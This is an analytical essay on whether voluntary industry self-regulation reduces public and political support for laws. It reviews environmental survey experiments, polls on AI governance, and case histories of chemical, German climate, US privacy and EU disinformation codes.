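If voluntary restraint stops people from campaigning for a law, hearing about a voluntary programme should reduce their support for the law. Researchers can test this by describing a programme and asking people how much they support a law on the same issue. They have found both falls in support, which they call crowding out, and rises, which they call crowding in. In the experiment with the largest effect, support for strict environmental laws fell by 20 points out of 100 among activists who read that a whole industry had joined an ambitious programme. When researchers described a single company's efforts, support rose a little or did not change.

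These experiments are about the environment. Nobody appears to have run one on the voluntary safety programmes of AI companies.

### A whole industry and a strict law

Malhotra and colleagues asked people to rate a strict law before and after reading about a voluntary programme. The study covered six environmental issues, and the laws included a ban on plastic food packaging and a complete ban on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. The participants were members of the public, government officials and activists. The activists were people affiliated with Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation.

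When the whole industry joined and the programme was ambitious, support for the law fell by 20 points among the Audubon affiliates, 11 among officials and about 10 among the public. The affiliates, who are committed environmentalists, probably started with the highest support and so had the furthest to fall. Activists also know how much work it takes to get a law passed, so they may be more willing to accept an improvement that doesn't require a campaign.

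Voluntary programmes that only half the industry joined barely changed anyone's support for regulation. When every company took part, shallow programmes reduced support among the public and officials almost as much as deep ones.

This pattern is hard to explain if people were weighing the environmental benefit. Suppose, in the packaging example, that all firms are the same size and those outside the programme use no recycled material. Average recycled content is 35% if half the industry joins the deep programme and uses 70%, and 30% if the whole industry joins the shallow one and uses 30%. The deep programme does slightly more good, but the shallow one, with full participation, reduced support for a ban. The ban would eliminate plastic packaging, which neither programme does. People may have been reacting to whether any companies were still refusing to act, since a law is the usual way to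 deal with companies that refuse.

An industry that wants to avoid a strict law could therefore get most of the political benefit from a cheap programme, if it can stop firms from free-riding.

### Single companies and milder laws

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that news of a company's voluntary change could increase support for a law requiring the same change. Their two studies covered practices that companies had begun to adopt, such as sustainable forestry and selling eggs from cage-free hens. They had considered that the news might make people think companies were handling the problem, or might alert people to an issue that needed a law. The results fit the second possibility better.

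The effect depended on people's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe the earlier finding as a moderate increase in support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is the usual label for companies' voluntary efforts on such issues.) A conservative who worries that a rule will hurt business may be reassured to learn that a business has already adopted the practice. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

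Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the US population. They preregistered both, meaning they published their plans before collecting data, so they could not pick the analysis that gave the most striking result.

The first experiment used Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and asked about bills that would put a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. Some participants read about the pledges and others did not. The researchers also told some participants that Coca-Cola supported such a bill, others that it opposed one, and the rest nothing about its position. Coca-Cola has taken both positions in different places, so neither statement was false.

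The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They did make people think better of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but this did not help the company persuade anyone for or against the bill. The result casts doubt on the idea that companies can build up goodwill through voluntary action and then use it to gain influence in a lobbying campaign, at least with the general public.

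Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to make opinion as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because most people have no firm view on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest fall in support for regulation on this issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees in material drawn from the marketing of Walmart and Friends of the Earth, an environmental group whose support made the efforts more credible. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. The experiment covered a ban on lawn and garden use, a full ban and a labelling requirement.

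People who read about Walmart's efforts became more supportive of regulation. They rated the rules about 3 points higher out of 100 than people who did not read about the efforts, and about 5 points higher than they themselves had before reading. The 3-point difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the differences of opinion between participants. Kim and colleagues consider it too small to matter in practice.

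### Two beliefs that pull in opposite directions

A small overall change in support for regulation can result from larger effects that offset each other. After reading about Walmart's efforts, participants thought the company was less likely to oppose the rules, a belief associated with more support for them. But they also thought the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support.

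Suppose, with invented numbers, that the belief that companies will accept a law adds 7 points to support for regulation, and the belief that the problem is being fixed takes away 4. Support rises by 3 points. If the rest of the industry then joins, people may become much more confident that the problem is being fixed, but not much more confident that companies will accept a law. If the second belief now takes away 12 points, support falls by 5 instead. Both beliefs would affect support in each case, and the result would depend on which one the news strengthened more.

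This explanation fits the evidence on single companies and whole industries, but it is less well supported than the 3-point rise. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned what people read but could not do the same for what they believed. Someone who already dislikes regulation may be quicker to conclude that Walmart has solved the problem, in which case the attitude would cause the belief.

People's general view of business and government may affect how they react to news of a voluntary programme. In *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, Kolcava and Bernauer (2021) surveyed 1,677 Swiss adults about peat, plastic packaging, pension fund investments and textiles. People who thought that companies and the state generally work together on environmental problems were more favourable to self-regulation. People who thought that one side obstructs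 the other tended to want either companies or the government to take charge. The survey shows only that these attitudes are correlated, but it suggests why the same announcement might lead one person to stop supporting a law and another to see the law as the next step.

### Accusations of greenwashing

If a cheap, industry-wide programme can reduce support for a law, critics might restore that support by exposing how little the programme does. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults. Greenwashing means making a business look better for the environment than it is.

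Half of the experiment was about shops and disposable plastic, and the other half about car importers and greenhouse gas emissions. One group of participants read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as a promise by retailers to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, equal to almost 5% of the plastic waste from Swiss households. A third group read the same text about voluntary efforts, followed by what looked like a magazine article attacking those efforts. The article on shops argued that paper packaging is no better than plastic, and that a retailer that was serious would sell fewer ready-made salads and sandwiches.

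People who read the attack rated the companies' voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale (about 11 points out of 100) than people who read the neutral text. They were also more doubtful that protecting the environment was in the companies' interest.

Their views on regulation hardly changed. Support for drastic legal limits on disposable products or on petrol and diesel cars did not change significantly. Support for making companies report on their progress was 0.16 points higher (about 3 points out of 100) than among people who had read only the companies' side, and this difference was only weakly significant. The clearest effect was on support for reporting by car importers, which was 0.27 points higher.

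One reason may be that many people already wanted strict rules on disposable products, so support had little room to grow. Kolcava also found that people who read the attack on retailers put more responsibility on consumers. Some may have decided to avoid the packaging themselves instead of asking for a law against it. People would be less likely to respond that way to AI, because an individual can do little about the risk that somebody else misuses a powerful model.

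The text about voluntary efforts did not significantly change support for regulation in either industry, even though it described the efforts of a whole sector. The average effect may hide political differences. After reading the text, people on the left and people with strong environmental views became somewhat less supportive of regulation, while people on the right became slightly more supportive, though this increase was not statistically significant. The increase on the right resembles the pattern among American conservatives. Kolcava suggests these participants may see a law as a minimum standard that follows once companies have acted.

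Not every Swiss result points to a small effect. An earlier paper, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), drew the conclusion in its title from a study of a national referendum. A company's assurances may carry more weight on this issue than on plastic waste, because people can see packaging in their own kitchens but have to rely on others to tell them how a company treats workers or rivers on another continent.

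### Green investing before a real vote

Most of these studies collected opinions with no money at stake. In *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023), researchers at Swiss and American universities, used real money. They recruited 2,051 people in May 2023, a few weeks before Switzerland voted on a law to reach net zero emissions by 2050.

Participants first chose which of two real investment funds to put 1,000 Swiss francs in. For one group, the researchers labelled one fund as a climate fund and described both funds' climate performance. The other group saw only ordinary financial information. The researchers invested the money for ten randomly selected participants according to their choices and paid them the proceeds after a year. After choosing a fund, participants read the arguments for and against the law and could donate part of their payout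 to either campaign.

With the label, 76% of participants chose the climate fund, compared with 30% without it. The group with the label also gave slightly more to the campaign for the law, 35.1 francs against 31.2 after subtracting donations to the other side, but the difference was not statistically significant. If acting for the climate in private makes people feel that they have done enough, this group should have given less.

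A non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero, because a small sample can miss a real effect. The researchers later ran a similar experiment in the United Kingdom, linked to a parliamentary campaign on climate. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), rejects crowding out and reports estimates that suggest modest crowding in. The small positive effect appears in the combined Swiss and British data, according to *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026), a summary by the University of St. Gallen, where two of the researchers work.

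This is the best-designed study of the group, but it tests a related question, whether people who can invest in a climate fund become less willing to support a law. Participants did not read that an industry had promised to restrain itself, so they had less reason to conclude that the problem was being solved. The study is good evidence against the idea that a private good deed reduces people's willingness to act politically, but much weaker evidence about the effect of an industry-wide code of conduct.

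### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Who acted | Law that people were asked about | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | Half or all of an industry | Strict laws, such as bans | Down 10 to 20 points if all firms joined an ambitious programme; little change if half joined |
| Dana and Nadler | Companies that changed a practice | The same practice made compulsory | Up, depending on people's politics |
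| Kim and colleagues, first study | Coca-Cola | Bottle deposits | No significant change |
| Kim and colleagues, second study | Walmart, with an environmental group's backing | Insecticide rules, from labels to a full ban | Up about 3 points |
| Kim and colleagues, repeat of the 2018 test | A whole industry | A strict law | No significant change |
| Kolcava | Swiss retailers or car importers | Compulsory reports; drastic legal limits | No significant change |
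| *Green Investing and Political Behavior* | Participants, as investors | Swiss climate law; British climate campaign | No fall, perhaps a slight rise |

The studies disagree partly because they looked at programmes with different numbers of companies. In one experiment, Malhotra and colleagues found that a programme greatly reduced support for regulation when the whole industry joined, but had almost no effect when half did. This suggests that one company's pledge is unlikely to reduce support for a law, and the studies of Coca-Cola and Walmart are consistent with that.

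But breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues repeated the industry-wide test and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the description, support fell by less than 2 points, and the fall was only marginally significant. In the original test, support among the public fell by about 10 points.

The strictness of the law probably matters too. If companies have promised to use more recycled plastic, people who wanted a ban on plastic packaging can settle for this milder measure. But if companies have already stopped buying eggs from caged hens, a law against cages would require nothing more of them, and their example shows that the law is practical. This fits the theoretical prediction that voluntary action hurts demanding laws and helps laws that copy it. However, no experiment in the table varied only the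 strictness of the law and reported the difference. The rules in the Walmart study ranged from a label to a full ban, and support still rose overall.

Invented programmes also differ from real ones. An experimenter can tell people something clear and striking, that every company in an industry has joined. Real programmes rarely achieve this, and real announcements usually come from one company's marketing department. Kim and colleagues deliberately used announcements of this kind, so their results are a better guide to the effect of a typical corporate pledge. The results of Malhotra and colleagues are a better guide to what would happen if an industry acted together.

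Asking people the same question twice may also inflate an effect. It makes the measurement more precise, because researchers can compare each person's two answers, but it also makes the experiment's purpose obvious, and some people will change their answer because they think they are supposed to. In the Walmart study, the change was about 5 points when researchers compared people's first and second answers, and about 3 when they compared separate groups. Such inflation could account for some of the fall in the original industry-wide test. It doesn't explain why the fall disappeared in the repeat, because the repeat also asked people twice.

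The remaining explanation is timing. By the time of the repeat, companies' environmental pledges were common in the news, and Kim and colleagues worried that participants might already assume companies were acting. If so, reading about one more programme would tell them little. Experiments could then underestimate the effect of voluntary action over many years, because earlier pledges would already have influenced even the participants who read nothing about a programme.

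The evidence suggests that one company's efforts have almost no effect on the general public's support for regulation, and that an industry-wide programme reduces it by between zero and 10 points. A fall of 5 points or less looks more likely after the failed replication. The results for activists and officials are less certain, because the later experiments in the table sampled ordinary citizens or voters. The 20-point fall among Audubon affiliates therefore comes from only one experiment, although activists' reactions matter most if voluntary restraint works by stopping campaigns.

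### From opinions to laws

The same change in average support can have different political consequences. An average fall of 10 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone became slightly less supportive of a law but still favoured it, or that a tenth of participants went from complete support to complete opposition. The second would be a greater threat to a bill, particularly if those people had planned to campaign for it.

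Support is also different from effort, since someone can say in a survey that they favour a law but decide that campaigning for it is no longer worth the trouble. The Swiss donations come closer to measuring effort, but participants gave from money they had just received from the researchers. A better measure would be whether environmental groups move staff and money away from a bill after an industry announces a programme. Kim and colleagues point out that their experiments cannot show whether voluntary efforts persuade activists to target companies instead of legislation, or make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly.

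The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested whether a voluntary programme changed how legislators voted on a bill. The officials in the study by Malhotra and colleagues only gave their opinions in a survey. Kolcava distinguishes a change in what citizens want from a change in what governments do, and tests only the first. An official who tells a researcher that a ban now seems less necessary might still vote for it because the party has promised it, and one who still favours the ban might cite the industry's programme as a reason to delay the vote.

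Most of the experiments also leave out rival campaigns, which can change opinion as much as news of a voluntary programme. Heeb and colleagues report that support for the Swiss climate law fell from 72% in mid-May 2023 to 63% in early June, as both sides put up posters and bought advertisements. The law passed with 59.1% of the vote. A voluntary programme that reduced support by a few points would probably not have changed that result, but it could have decided a closer vote, such as the one in 2021, when 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected an earlier climate law.

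### What people think about rules for AI

The closest evidence on AI compares government rules with company rules in principle. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, which let them measure how much each one affected people's choices.

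Participants slightly preferred government authority. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, and the effect of government authority was about a quarter as large. Participants in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments. Those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies. For proposals about AI in the workplace, participants had no clear preference overall.

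The margin was much wider when AIPI, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, asked American voters directly. In its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The countries and the wording differ, so the two surveys do not contradict each other. But people who say they want the government in charge may care more about whether a proposal puts safety first than about who runs it. If so, a voluntary programme that looked serious about safety could weaken demand for a law even among people who would prefer one.

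The AIPI poll also suggests that support for strict measures is soft. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the poll offered standards as a milder alternative. The poll did not mention companies restraining themselves, but the fall resembles the drop in support for a packaging ban among people who read about recycled plastic.

There are also reasons to expect AI companies' promises to have less effect than those in the environmental experiments. One is that many people distrust AI companies. In Verasight's June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 9.1% thought that the rules AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public. People who doubt the companies' motives may not believe that a safety framework has solved anything. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who trusted technology companies were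 about as likely to want AI regulation as people who did not. If this reflects the causal effect of trust, a framework that made a company more trusted would not by itself reduce support for a law.

In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating AI (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025). These messages were about the technology's effects, so a company's promise to test its models might not reduce support for regulation in the same way.

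Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments a score of zero for what they had published about the security of model weights. If people respond as they did in Switzerland, critics who publicise such failures would damage the companies' reputations much more than they would increase demand for a law.

An experiment could settle much of this question at modest cost. Researchers could tell participants that one, half or all of the leading AI developers have a safety framework, and vary whether the framework only requires tests or also requires a company to stop development if a model fails them. They could then ask some participants whether they support a law that makes the same framework compulsory, and others whether they support a law that requires a government licence for each model. Legislators and their staff would be the most useful participants,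 since few members of the public have read, or are likely to read, a safety framework.

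## Four industries that regulated themselves and the laws that came later

The experiments measure what people think after reading about a voluntary programme, but not whether legislators then drop a law. Four well-documented cases provide some evidence on that: the American chemical industry after the Bhopal disaster, German industry's 1995 promise on climate, American websites and advertisers in the early years of online privacy, and social media companies facing European rules on disinformation. In all four, self-regulation may have delayed a law, usually by two to four years. The evidence that it prevented a law permanently is much weaker.

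A voluntary programme may explain only some of the years between a proposal and a law. Elections can also delay a bill by changing who is in charge, and some bills are delayed because nobody knows how to write them.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

Eight months after the Bhopal leak of December 1984, a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital, so Americans could no longer assume that such accidents only happened abroad. Lyon writes in *Regulation* that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, found in a survey that the public trusted chemical firms about as little as tobacco and nuclear power firms.

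In 1988 the association adopted Responsible Care, which Canadian manufacturers had started three years earlier, and required every member to join. Its members made about 90% of the country's basic industrial chemicals. Fred Webber, a former president of the association, called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate". Large firms did most of the work of designing and promoting it. Prakash explains in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures* that these firms expected to receive most of the goodwill, so they could tolerate free-riding by smaller firms.

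In 1986, before the American Responsible Care programme began, Congress passed a law that made companies report their toxic releases. In 1990, after the programme had begun, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make plants plan for accidental releases and created a federal board to investigate chemical accidents. Both laws addressed the danger that Bhopal had exposed. Responsible Care did not prevent the second law, though it may have softened it.

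The law on testing and restricting chemicals changed much more slowly. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling about 62,000 existing chemicals without testing them. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban, and the agency largely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under the act. Congress's auditors recommended changes to the act in 1994, but President Obama did not sign a reform until June 2016.

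Voluntary action explains at most part of that 22-year wait. In 1998 the industry association agreed with the EPA and an environmental group to supply basic safety data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals, which made compulsory testing look less urgent. But Congress passed few major environmental laws between 1990 and 2016, even on subjects where no industry had a comparable programme, so reform would probably have been slow even without Responsible Care.

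The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, began calling for reform in 2009. American states had started to restrict chemicals on their own, and the European Union had passed a stricter law. The 2016 act required the EPA to review existing chemicals and made it easier for the agency to order tests, but it also limited what states could do. The House passed it 403 to 12. At the signing, Obama said the old system had been so burdensome that the country could not even uphold a ban on asbestos. He was describing defects in the 1976 act, which would have existed whether or not the industry's own programme had worked.

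The best evidence that Responsible Care affected a law comes from plant security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Jon Corzine proposed a bill to require chemical plants to assess their vulnerability to attack and consider safer chemicals or processes. In June 2002 the association added a security code to Responsible Care. A Senate committee approved Corzine's bill unanimously the next month, but the full Senate never voted on it. Congress did not pass a chemical plant security law until October 2006.

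Senior officials did not think the code was enough. Tom Ridge, the president's homeland security adviser, and Christine Whitman, the head of the EPA, wrote in the *Washington Post* in October 2002 that voluntary efforts alone could not give Americans the assurance they deserved. The association's members ran a small minority of the plants that held dangerous quantities of chemicals. A month later Republicans won control of the Senate, and an opponent of Corzine's bill took over the committee. The election explains the delay at least as well as the code does.

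The code's influence is easier to see in the 2006 law, which was weaker than Corzine's bill. The government could not reject a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, so it could not insist on safer chemicals. It could also approve security programmes that private bodies had written, which could include the industry's own code.

### Germany's shelved energy tax

In the early 1990s German industry faced a possible tax on energy or carbon, which the European Commission had proposed for all member states in 1992. It also faced a possible waste heat ordinance, which would have made factories recover heat they were releasing into the air. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government had promised large cuts in national emissions and was about to host a United Nations climate conference in Berlin.

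Industry associations published their declaration in March 1995, a few weeks before the conference. According to the German entry in *G8 Environmental Futures Forum 2000* (2000), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 19 associations backed an expanded version dated 27 March 1996. They accounted for about 80% of industrial energy use and more than 99% of public electricity generation, according to the European Environment Agency, which classed the deal as a "Gentlemen's agreement" with no legal basis. In return, the government agreed to put voluntary action ahead of the ordinance and the tax. Officials discussed keeping both in reserve for free-riders.

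Kleemann records that the associations promised to cut their "specific" carbon dioxide emissions, meaning emissions per unit of output, by 20% between 1990 and 2005. If a factory emits 20% less per tonne of steel but makes 25% more steel, its total emissions stay the same.

The promise was also easier to keep than it looked. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that by 1994 and 1995, before signing the 1996 version, industry had already achieved most of the cuts it promised for 2005. Inefficient East German factories had closed or modernised after reunification in 1990, which lowered emissions regardless of the declaration. If the declaration did delay regulation, industry had to do very little extra in return.

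The energy tax came four years after the first declaration. Social Democrats and Greens won the 1998 election, and in April 1999 they introduced an ecological tax reform that taxed electricity and raised taxes on fuels. The declaration was still in force and industry had not broken its promise, but the new government wanted the tax more than the old one had.

This makes it doubtful that the declaration stopped the tax. A European tax needed the consent of every member state, and Britain refused. Kohl's coalition was divided over whether Germany should act alone while it was still paying for reunification. The tax would probably have failed in 1995 even without the declaration, but the declaration gave ministers a more attractive reason for dropping it than disagreement within the coalition.

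Self-regulation is more likely to have prevented the waste heat ordinance. The government could have issued it under an existing law, with the consent of the chamber that represents the German states, so it needed much less political support than a new tax. The ordinance never took effect, but industry had resisted the draft for years, and a reluctant government might not have issued it even without self-regulation.

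Voluntary action also influenced how the tax treated industry. In a further agreement of 9 November 2000, industry promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 28% by 2005 and six greenhouse gases by 35% by 2012, both from 1990 levels. The International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts* reports that the government, in return, would "postpone regulatory measures" and take industry's contribution into account in the tax. Manufacturers already paid only a fifth of the new rates, and fear of foreign competition would have led to some discount even without an agreement. In 2001, Britain gave energy-intensive firms a large discount on its own energy tax, but only if they accepted binding targets.

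The higher targets suggest that the threat of regulation mattered. Kohl's government had accepted a promise that industry had already largely kept, while its successor, which had just imposed a tax, got a more demanding one. A description of German climate policy on European Sources Online calls the 2000 agreement the "core tool" for industry and lists it alongside the tax. By then the voluntary programme was no longer a substitute for regulation. In 2005 many of the same plants also came under the European Union's emissions trading system, which limits total emissions by law.

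### Online privacy in the United States

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites. In its main random sample, 92% collected personal information and 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one within four months. For adults, the agency gave industry more time to regulate itself and gave Congress a model law to use if that failed.

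Industry responded with the privacy seal, a badge for websites that agreed to follow certain rules and accept monitoring. By July 1999 the largest scheme, TRUSTe, had more than 500 members and its main rival had 42. Together the schemes covered a tiny part of the web. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, nevertheless told a House subcommittee that a law was "not appropriate at this time". The FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), the written version of that testimony, justifies this by arguing that self-regulation was the least intrusive and most efficient way to protect privacy while technology was changing so fast.

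According to the same testimony, only 10% of sites in a sample of busy websites had addressed all four of the agency's basic principles: telling users what a site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their data and keeping the data secure. A site passed if it posted one relevant statement on each. Pitofsky gave the industry a B+ for its progress. Representative Edward Markey said it deserved "a big fat F" and that the findings made a law more necessary, American Banker reported.

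Ten months later the FTC changed its advice. In its new survey, 20% of sites that collected personal information met all four principles at least in part, and 8% of sites displayed a seal. Among the busiest sites the figures were 42% and 45%. In *Privacy Online* (2000), a majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a law because industry efforts alone "have not been sufficient". Self-regulation had therefore delayed the agency's support for a general law by just under two years, from July 1998 to May 2000.

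Advertising networks place advertisements on many websites and can follow users from one to another. Eight of them announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at an FTC workshop in November 1999. They then negotiated a code with officials, hoping to avoid new federal privacy rules, according to *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling* by the law firm WilmerHale. The networks agreed to tell users about tracking, let them opt out and submit to outside checks.

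According to the FTC, NAI members had more than 90% of the network advertising business by revenue and advertisements served. The agency's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised the NAI code but still asked for "backstop legislation", because only a law could bind companies that had not joined, companies that entered the market later, and members that dropped out. Firms that followed an approved code would count as complying with the law, and the FTC thought the NAI code would probably qualify.

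Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, arguing that the majority could not say who the other 10% were, and that asking for a law just after companies had agreed to a code would discourage industries from writing codes. This is a reasonable worry, but the NAI's later history supports the majority. Members left once the threat of a law had passed. The initiative had 12 members in November 2000 and two in 2002 and 2003, according to the World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative*. From 2002 it also admitted associate members who did not have to follow the code.

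The World Privacy Forum, a research and campaign group, counted companies and doubts that the NAI ever represented a majority of the industry. The FTC measured NAI members' share of business, and its figure may still have been right for 2000 because a few companies dominated the market. Both measures matter to a legislator, since a small company can become a large one within a few years.

The official advice changed again in October 2001, under a chairman appointed by President George W. Bush. Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, called for "more law enforcement, not more laws" and announced a 50% increase in resources for privacy. He praised industry for posting privacy notices, but gave other reasons for opposing a new privacy law. He said a recent financial privacy law had produced a flood of notices that hardly anyone could understand. He also argued that rules for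 the internet alone would ignore data companies collected offline, that nobody had measured the costs properly, and that the agency could do more with existing laws. Another commissioner, Anthony (2001), in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda*, replied that the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself.

The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, says industry's claims about self-regulation were the "principal reason" that Congress failed to act. It also says that advertising companies created the NAI in response to the FTC's 2000 call for a law, but the companies had announced it six months before that call.

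The record suggests that privacy seals were not the only reason Congress passed no general privacy law. By 2000 the FTC had told Congress twice that voluntary programmes were not enough, and Congress still did not pass one. Then came a new administration, a collapse in technology shares and the attacks of September 11, none of which depended on the seals. A general law was also much harder to pass than the one for children, because it would have covered nearly every commercial website and protected a less sympathetic group.

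The two-year delay may still have mattered. In 1998 Congress passed a privacy law that the FTC had requested. By the time the agency requested a general privacy law, only eight months remained before the administration changed, so a short delay may have become a long one. We can't know whether Congress would have passed a general law in 1998, but this account is more plausible than one in which weak codes persuaded legislators for decades.

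Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. In June 2026 House members debated a Republican draft of what Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* called a "long-elusive" federal standard. By September experts thought a law was very unlikely that year, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). States have acted instead, beginning with California in 2018. Twenty-three now have comprehensive privacy laws, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a press release from a technology trade association. The association wants one national framework because differing state laws raise its members' costs, although their industry wrote codes in 2000 to avoid a federal law.

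### Disinformation on European platforms

In April 2018, the European Commission asked online platforms to write a code on disinformation by July and said that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. News had broken a month earlier that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. European elections were due in May 2019, and no law could have been ready by then because making a European law usually takes about two years.

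Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. The signatories promised to label political advertisements, close fake accounts, cut off advertising income to sites that spread disinformation and give researchers more data. A panel of media organisations, fact-checkers and academics advised on the draft and objected that it had no measurable goals or means of enforcement.

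The Commission came to a similar view in its September 2020 assessment, which found that platforms were applying the code unevenly, used different definitions and gave outsiders too little data to check their claims. Věra Jourová, the vice-president in charge, said it was time to go beyond self-regulation. In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a general law on online platforms, which the European Union adopted in October 2022.

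The EU's Digital Services Act built on the industry's voluntary code on disinformation. The act makes very large platforms assess and reduce certain risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and lists joining a code of conduct as one way to reduce them. Regulators may count it against a platform if it refuses to join without a proper explanation. Outside auditors must check whether signatories keep their commitments. Platforms and other organisations signed a much longer version of the disinformation code in June 2022, and it has been an official code of conduct under the act since July 2025.

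The EU's Digital Services Act turned some promises from the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation into legal duties. Very large platforms must now keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry and give approved researchers access to data. Breaches, which risked only embarrassment under the code, can now bring fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Other commitments are still optional. Twitter left the code in May 2023. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, although the 2022 version of the code envisaged them. The act still applies to both companies but does not require fact-checks, so signatories can still drop their most politically sensitive promises.

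If the code delayed a law at all, the delay was short. It was at most the two years and eight months between April 2018, when the Commission could have proposed a law, and December 2020, when it did. But the outgoing Commission had little time left in office, and its successor promised a Digital Services Act in July 2019, before the review of the code was finished. That law also covered illegal content and unsafe products, so the European Union would almost certainly have passed some version of it without the code.

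It is less clear whether the act would have dealt with disinformation without the code. Most false statements are legal, and the Commission was wary of deciding which ones platforms should remove. France passed a law in December 2018 that lets judges order the removal of some false claims before elections, so legislation was possible, but many governments would have found a European version unacceptable. The code probably made part of the act easier to write, because it gave the Commission a set of duties for platforms on advertisements, fake accounts and data that did not require officials to judge whether a statement was true.

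### Delay is better supported than prevention

| Case | Share of the industry that joined | What happened to the law | Delay the programme might explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical accidents | Makers of about 90% of basic chemicals | Passed in 1986 and 1990 | None for the first law |
| US chemical testing | The same | Reformed in 2016 | Unclear; Congress was slow on most environmental laws |
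| US chemical plant security | A small minority of the plants at risk | Passed in 2006, weaker than the first bill | Up to four years |
| German energy tax | About 80% of industrial energy use | Passed in 1999, with low rates for industry | Up to four years |
| German waste heat ordinance | The same | Never issued | Possibly prevented |
| US online privacy | 8% of websites had a seal; over 90% of network advertising | No general federal law by December 2026 | Nearly two years, perhaps more |
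| EU disinformation | Most of the largest platforms | Passed in 2022, with the code built in | Up to two years and eight months |

Most of these laws were eventually passed, and where one was not, the industry's programme was only one of the obstacles. Self-regulation may have prevented the German ordinance and American privacy law, but neither case proves that it did.

The evidence that self-regulation weakened later laws is almost as strong as the evidence that it delayed them. American chemical plants got security rules that could not require any particular measure, and German manufacturers paid a tax at a fifth of the normal rate. Both industries also lobbied hard, and it is difficult to separate the effect of a code from the effect of the lobbyists who cited it. The clearest examples of industry codes being written into law are in Europe. The FTC planned something similar for the NAI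 code, and the American chemical security law allowed it.

Changes in political control had larger effects than the programmes did. Germany passed its tax soon after an election. In the United States, the security bill stalled and the FTC reversed its advice soon after other elections. This suggests that voluntary restraint plays a modest role. It helps an industry most when a government is close to acting and may soon lose office, because a delay of a year or two can then put off action until the government's opponents take over.

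Broad participation in self-regulation did not protect firms from regulation as well as the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues would suggest. The NAI's members held more than 90% of their market, but a majority of FTC commissioners still wanted a law because of the companies that had not joined. Officials who enforce rules may pay more attention to these companies than survey participants do.

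### How famous cases bias the answer

The most successful attempts to forestall a law are probably the hardest to find. If a programme calms people early, nobody drafts a bill, holds a hearing or asks officials for their reasons, so historians have little to study, whereas a programme that fails after a public fight leaves thousands of pages of records.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 industries adopt codes. The code ends the campaign for a law in 60 of them, and a law passes anyway in the other 40. Researchers publish studies of 20 industries where a law passed, but only three where the code prevented one. Prevention then appears in 13% of the published cases, although it happened in 60% of the industries.

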